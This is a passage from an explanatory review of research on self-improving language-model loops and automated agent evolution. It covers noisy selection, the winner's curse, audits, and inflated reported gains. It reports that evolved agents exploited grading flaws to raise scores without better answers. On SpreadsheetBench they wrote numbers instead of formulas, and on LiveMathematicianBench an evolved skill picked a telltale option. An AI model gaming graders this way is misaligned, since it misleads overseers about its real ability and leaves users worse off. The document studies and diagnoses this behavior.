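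PACE's guarantee also covers only a single rewrite tested on fresh items, so either picking the best of four rewrites first or reusing the items voids it. Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on isolated decisions, where it avoided the losses that greedy acceptance had with 16 items but gained almost nothing. In exploratory whole runs, they used a related test with variable stakes. With 64 items, the 1.5B model gained 16.0 points on TREC, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. On Banking77, the test accepted no rewrites, while greedy acceptance lost 3.6 points. But each method had only three runs, and greedy acceptance did not lose accuracy on Banking77 with 64 items in the pre-registered runs.

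### A guarantee for the whole run

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a rule that limits the chance of even one false acceptance in an entire run. The model that writes the proposals is told only which ones the loop accepted, not their scores on the evaluation items. Those items can therefore influence later proposals only through the sequence of decisions, and REUSE divides its permitted chance of error among all possible sequences.

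This makes the rule very strict. With eight proposals per round and a 5% error rate for the whole run, a proposal in round ten, after two acceptances, is allowed at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of passing by luck. To pass, it would have to win at least 29 disagreements and lose none, which is impossible with 16 items.

Sun and colleagues therefore used evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items. A language model adjusted a program that classifies types of forest cover, over 200 rounds and in 30 runs per set size. With 2,000 items, greedy acceptance accepted about 390 changes across all runs, of which 75 brought no real gain. REUSE, the stricter rule, accepted about 96, all of them real improvements. Yet the final programs were equally good, with real gains of 7.04 points for greedy acceptance and 7.02 for REUSE.

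### A separate audit

A designer can also keep the acceptance rule and correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses to score candidates with 16 selection items.

Without the audit, loops with 16 items overstated their gain by 10.8 points on average over 151 runs, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. With a 64-item audit, the average error was zero and the root-mean-square error was 5.7 points. This is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so the audit is too imprecise to show whether a single run made modest progress. Doubling it to 128 items only reduces the root-mean-square error to 4.4 points. A designer would need a few hundred items to measure a gain of a few points reliably.

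Shrinking each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate of $h_w^2$ requires no extra evaluations and removes nearly all of the average bias, but the typical error remains at 10.7 points. The estimate comes from differences between rewrites, which don't reflect luck that all the rewrites inherit from the current version.

The audit doesn't improve the instruction, and it works only if its results don't influence selection. If a designer audits ten runs and keeps the one with the best audit score, that score is again subject to the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in reports of prompt searches, where the winner's score on reused items may not predict its performance on new ones.

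Many studies lack such a check. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% report results on tasks that played no part in selection. Only 22% ran the full loop at least twice and audited the outcomes. A language model did much of the initial work of classifying the studies. In a random sample that humans checked, the shares were 45% and 14%.

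Repeated runs matter because the real gain varies from run to run. Across Hu and Tang's eight greedy runs with the 1.5B model on TREC and 16 selection items, the real gain averaged 13.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. Even a perfect audit of one of these runs could therefore have been quite misleading about what the loop usually achieves.

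## A study of 1,030 agent-evolution runs: small gains lost, shortcuts kept

In Hu and Tang's loops, the model always gave the same answer to the same instruction and question. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Its steps usually differ between attempts, so it may solve a task once and fail it the next time, and its score varies even on a fixed set of tasks. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how this noise affects seven published methods for improving agents automatically in *The Resolution Hypothesis*.

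They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that these methods stall because true improvements are smaller than the resolution, not because the language model fails to generate any.

All seven methods leave the model's weights alone and change the text or code around it. This can be a prompt, a skill (a document of advice), a memory of earlier tasks, or the harness, the software through which the model sees a task and acts. Zeng and colleagues call each version an artifact. These are the selection rules they used on three of their four benchmarks:

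| Method | What changes | Which versions the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | prompt | those that beat their parent on three training tasks; validation scores then decide which become parents |
| SkillOpt-Lite | skill | those that score at least 2 points higher on validation tasks |
| Trace2Skill | skill | all proposed changes |
| ReasoningBank | memory | all proposed notes |
| HarnessLens | instructions, skills, tool descriptions | the best on validation tasks, after a check on training tasks |
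| Meta-Harness | harness code | the best of five on training tasks |
| AHE | harness code and text | the best of five on validation tasks |

The benchmarks cover household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). The study used six models, though not every method was run with every model. It included 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million test attempts.

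### Noise within one artifact and differences between runs

If someone runs a method once and tests the resulting artifact once, the variance of the score has two parts:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one artifact's score across repeats of the same test, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true quality across artifacts from separate runs of the same method.

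More testing reduces only the first part. Trace2Skill with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench had a $\sigma$ of 4.1 points and an estimated $\tau$ of zero, so averaging 16 tests would cut the standard deviation of its score to about 1 point. GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld had a $\sigma$ of 2.9 and a $\tau$ of 7.4, so 16 tests would cut the total standard deviation only from 7.9 to 7.4. A researcher has to run GEPA many times to learn how good it usually is there.

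Runs vary partly because an agent's memory depends on how its earlier attempts went. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compared web agents with and without memory and found that memory increased variance in 17 of 24 cases.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$N = \frac{15.7\,(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

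runs of each. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results in nine papers on agent evolution, and the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results came with an error bar. The table shows how many runs a lead of this size requires, and how often a comparison with one run per method would put the best of the four prompt, skill and memory methods first. Guessing would do so 25% of the time.

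| Benchmark | Runs per method, one test each | Runs per method, many tests each | Best method ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A consistent lead across many results is harder to attribute to luck. *SkillOpt*, the paper that introduced the method SkillOpt-Lite is derived from, reports that the method had the best score or tied for it in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. If the method were only as good as its strongest rival, luck that was independent across combinations would almost never produce that result. A grading flaw could produce it, if the method exploited the flaw better than its rivals did.

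### Do useful candidates exist?

To test the proposals separately from selection, Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills based on attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent then used each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks, for a total of 16,000 attempts. With a random skill, it succeeded 49.2% of the time. With the best skill for each task, the estimated success rate was 61.8%.

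Most of this difference is due to the winner's curse. Zeng and colleagues simulated 100 equally good skills, applied the same estimation method, and got 58.4%. The real advantage is therefore about 3.4 points. This estimate depends on how alike the method allows the skills to be, and under other settings it ranged from 2.2 points, which could be luck, to 6.4.

The 61.8% also depends on choosing a different skill for each task. The best single skill averaged 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the pool's mean. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that useful general skills exist. But if all 100 skills were equally good and each task had a success rate near 49%, luck alone would put the highest of the 100 averages, each over 160 attempts, about 10 points above the true rate. This gap would be somewhat smaller for tasks of unequal difficulty, like these, but luck could still account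 for most of the best skill's lead.

### Choosing between two candidates

Zeng and colleagues tested the selectors on a second pool of 100 skills. They gave each selector one or two attempts per skill and task, and estimated the skill's true quality from the remaining attempts.

Selecting by the result of a single attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The rules of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two attempts, did so 48.6% of the time. Language-model judges that read the whole attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%. Even when choosing from all 100 skills, no selector picked one as good as a perfect selector would pick from fewer than five.

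Such results are expected with so few attempts. Suppose one skill solves a task 50% of the time and another 55%. If each is tried once and ties are broken at random, the better skill ranks first 52.5% of the time. With 16 attempts each, it ranks first about 61% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 330 attempts each.

The measurement also makes the selectors look slightly worse than they are. Zeng and colleagues had only 6 to 14 remaining attempts per skill and task, so they often couldn't tell which of two skills was better, and they counted those cases as partly right and partly wrong. Even a perfect selector would therefore have scored below 100%.

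### Rising scores, flat results

Noisy selection should raise measured scores without raising real ones, as in Hu and Tang's loops. Zeng and colleagues retested every agent version from SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA runs on Terminal-Bench, using the same 18 validation tasks but with eight attempts per task instead of one. The scores recorded during the runs had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on the retest the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

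With 18 tasks, each success is worth 5.6 points, so the recorded improvement is one or two extra successes. The retest used the same tasks, so the gap came from lucky attempts by the accepted versions, not from accidental fit to those tasks.

All the runs started from the same artifact, but the true quality of their final artifacts varied with a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points. Each run had, in effect, taken a random walk, which makes it hard to compare methods even with thorough tests of every final artifact.

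### One sentence behind a large gain

Some published gains are far too large for noise to explain. *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026), a search for the smallest workable pipeline for improving skills, reported gains of 36 to 45 points on SpreadsheetBench. Zeng and colleagues got gains of 29 to 38 points on the same benchmark with artifacts from their own runs.

The researchers examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. A language model flagged instructions in the artifacts that might explain a gain. The researchers then picked the most likely one and added only that instruction to the original prompt. In the 27 cases with a gain above 3 points, the added instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

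The rule usually exploited a flaw in the grading or in the released version of the test. The researchers found such flaws on eight of the benchmarks. They repaired these evaluations and marked the same artifacts again, and the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. These are the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna on the seven of the eight where they also tested a rule:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Gain as released | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
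|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | grader reads formulas as empty cells | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | only a bare integer counts | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | one answer option is always correct | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | official instruction on answer format is missing | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | near-exact wording required | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
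| SearchQA | exact wording required | 9.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | exact wording required | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

The gains as released come from held-out tasks, but the same grader marked those too.

In most of these cases, the grader had been rejecting right answers, not accepting wrong ones. On SpreadsheetBench, repairing the grader raised the unimproved agent's score from 35.3% to 69.4%, but the improved agent's only from 73.7% to 75.3%. The improved agent had mostly learned to write numbers, which the original grader could read, instead of formulas. This is still score gaming in the sense used here, because the answers were hardly better and a user who wanted a working formula would be worse off.

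LiveMathematicianBench has a different kind of flaw. Some of its multiple-choice questions include an option stating that one of the others is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. This option appears in 85 questions and is correct in all of them, so an agent can pick it without doing any mathematics. Telling the models to choose it had limited effect. They did so in 4%, 54% and 27% of the relevant questions. The evolved skill was more effective, raising those rates to 67%, 86% and 92%. Besides telling the models to choose the option, it gives a reason, lists the wordings to look for and repeats the advice just before the final answer.

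A single sentence can produce a large gain without gaming the benchmark. Nine of the 27 cases come from benchmarks where the researchers found no shortcut. In the privacy test PUPA, for example, the sentence tells the agent to leave users' personal details out of requests to an outside service, which is the behavior the test is meant to measure. On HotpotQA, a gain of 5 to 8 points remained after the repair because GEPA had made the agent better at finding relevant articles.

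### Why noise favors shortcuts

A shortcut in the grading can raise the score on nearly every task at once, whereas a real improvement usually helps on a few tasks, and noise easily hides its effect on the total score.

On SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt-Lite tests each edit once on 39 validation tasks. Given the noise Zeng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 nano, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. An edit counts as an improvement only if the agent solves at least one more task with it than with the current version. By a rough calculation, an edit with no effect would pass this test a little over 40% of the time, one with a true gain of 6 points about 75% of the time, and one with a true gain of 30 points practically always.

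Writing numbers instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points under the original grader, and this behavior emerged in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano. It still raised scores by about 6 points under the repaired grader, because the repaired software couldn't evaluate some formulas. Only 2 of 12 artifacts evolved under the repaired grader kept the behavior. The comparison is imperfect because the later runs seem to have used other models, and half of the 12 artifacts contained the rule, but the agent didn't follow it.

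Large, real improvements have the same advantage when scores are noisy. On ALFWorld, the starting agent remembered only its last two steps. Meta-Harness and AHE improved two of the three models by 16 to 32 points there, and one run that changed only this memory limit gained 29 points. But starting agents seldom have such an obvious defect, and once a method has fixed it, the remaining improvements are smaller.

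Partial repairs leave a shortcut in place. For new runs on LiveMathematicianBench, Zeng and colleagues made the telltale option correct only half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash otherwise answered about 34% of these questions correctly, so choosing that option still raised its score. The model gained 5.2 points with GEPA and 3.8 with SkillOpt-Lite, and both gains came entirely from questions that contained the option.

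### Making small improvements visible

The most direct remedy is more testing. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times with 16 validation attempts per task instead of one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best artifact's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%, though they give no margin of error. With single attempts, an ordinary version sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck. Later versions didn't beat that score, so progress stopped within four rounds. Hu and Tang suspected the same lock-in in their own loops.

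Sixteen attempts cost 16 times as much, though, and they don't repair a faulty grader.

Zeng and colleagues also looked for less noisy signals. One is the share of an agent's checks, such as running a program's tests, whose error messages the agent can see. The variance of this share between repeated attempts was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of success or failure. But low noise alone doesn't make a signal useful for selection, because good and bad artifacts may also differ less on it. Zeng and colleagues recommend it only for diagnosis, since an agent that passes more checks doesn't necessarily solve more tasks.

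The two halves of the argument rest mostly on different benchmarks. The study tested proposals and selectors only on Terminal-Bench and audited large gains on every other benchmark it used. Only the SpreadsheetBench runs show noise favoring a large shortcut over a smaller gain from the same behavior. The study also leaves out evolutionary searches over programs, where a computer can often repeat tests with little compute and little variation. The developers of the seven methods don't seem to have published a reply.

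### Trying again instead of evolving

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether an evolved harness does better than giving the original agent more attempts. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench, giving each approach five rounds or five attempts.

Without access to the tasks' tests, agents using the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average in one attempt. They solved 72.3% when the model chose the best of five attempts, and 67.4% with AHE's evolved harness. With access to the tests, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 82.0% of tasks with the original harness and on 79.0% during harness evolution. Letting the agent revise its previous attempt, still with the original harness, raised the 82.0% to 87.1%.

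Wang and colleagues also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 others and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. They attribute the lack of improvement to overfitting, but the test could also have been too noisy to detect a small real gain. If the noise was similar to what Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points.

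Evolution did much better on unfamiliar video games, where the agent gets detailed feedback as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own memory, skills and tools raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. Doing the same with GPT-5.6 Terra raised its score from 21.1 to 38.2. These gains are large enough to distinguish from noise. But the agents adapted to each game separately, so the results don't show that an evolved harness would help with a new game.

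### New abilities in a model that never trained

Zeng and colleagues studied only models with fixed weights. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found related problems when a model trains on its own solutions. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and ran the same tests on an untrained copy as a control.

New abilities can be measured by counting the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. By this measure, even the untrained copy gained the ability to solve 7 of 25 competition problems (28%). A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing all of the first 128, and then a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128. Picking the problems with the lowest first scores therefore favors those where the model was unlucky, in the same way that picking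 the best member of a population favors members that were lucky.

Requiring two correct answers would rule out all seven "new" abilities, because each rested on only one. But when Xu and colleagues compared every pair of tests of the untrained model (110 comparisons), 5.8% of the problems still passed this stricter rule, which had looked perfect with a single control run.

They then combined eleven tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked each problem for a statistically significant improvement over this baseline. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 per run, while training on the model's own solutions improved results on at most two. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between the two training methods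 was small enough to be due to chance.

In one variant, the model generated several answers to each training problem and earned a reward for agreeing with the majority. During one run, average agreement rose from 78% to 86%, and the majority answer was correct more often. But the share of test answers that hit the length limit also rose, from 47% to 96%, mostly because the model repeated itself endlessly. A copy step that ranked models by agreement would have favored the later, more repetitive version.
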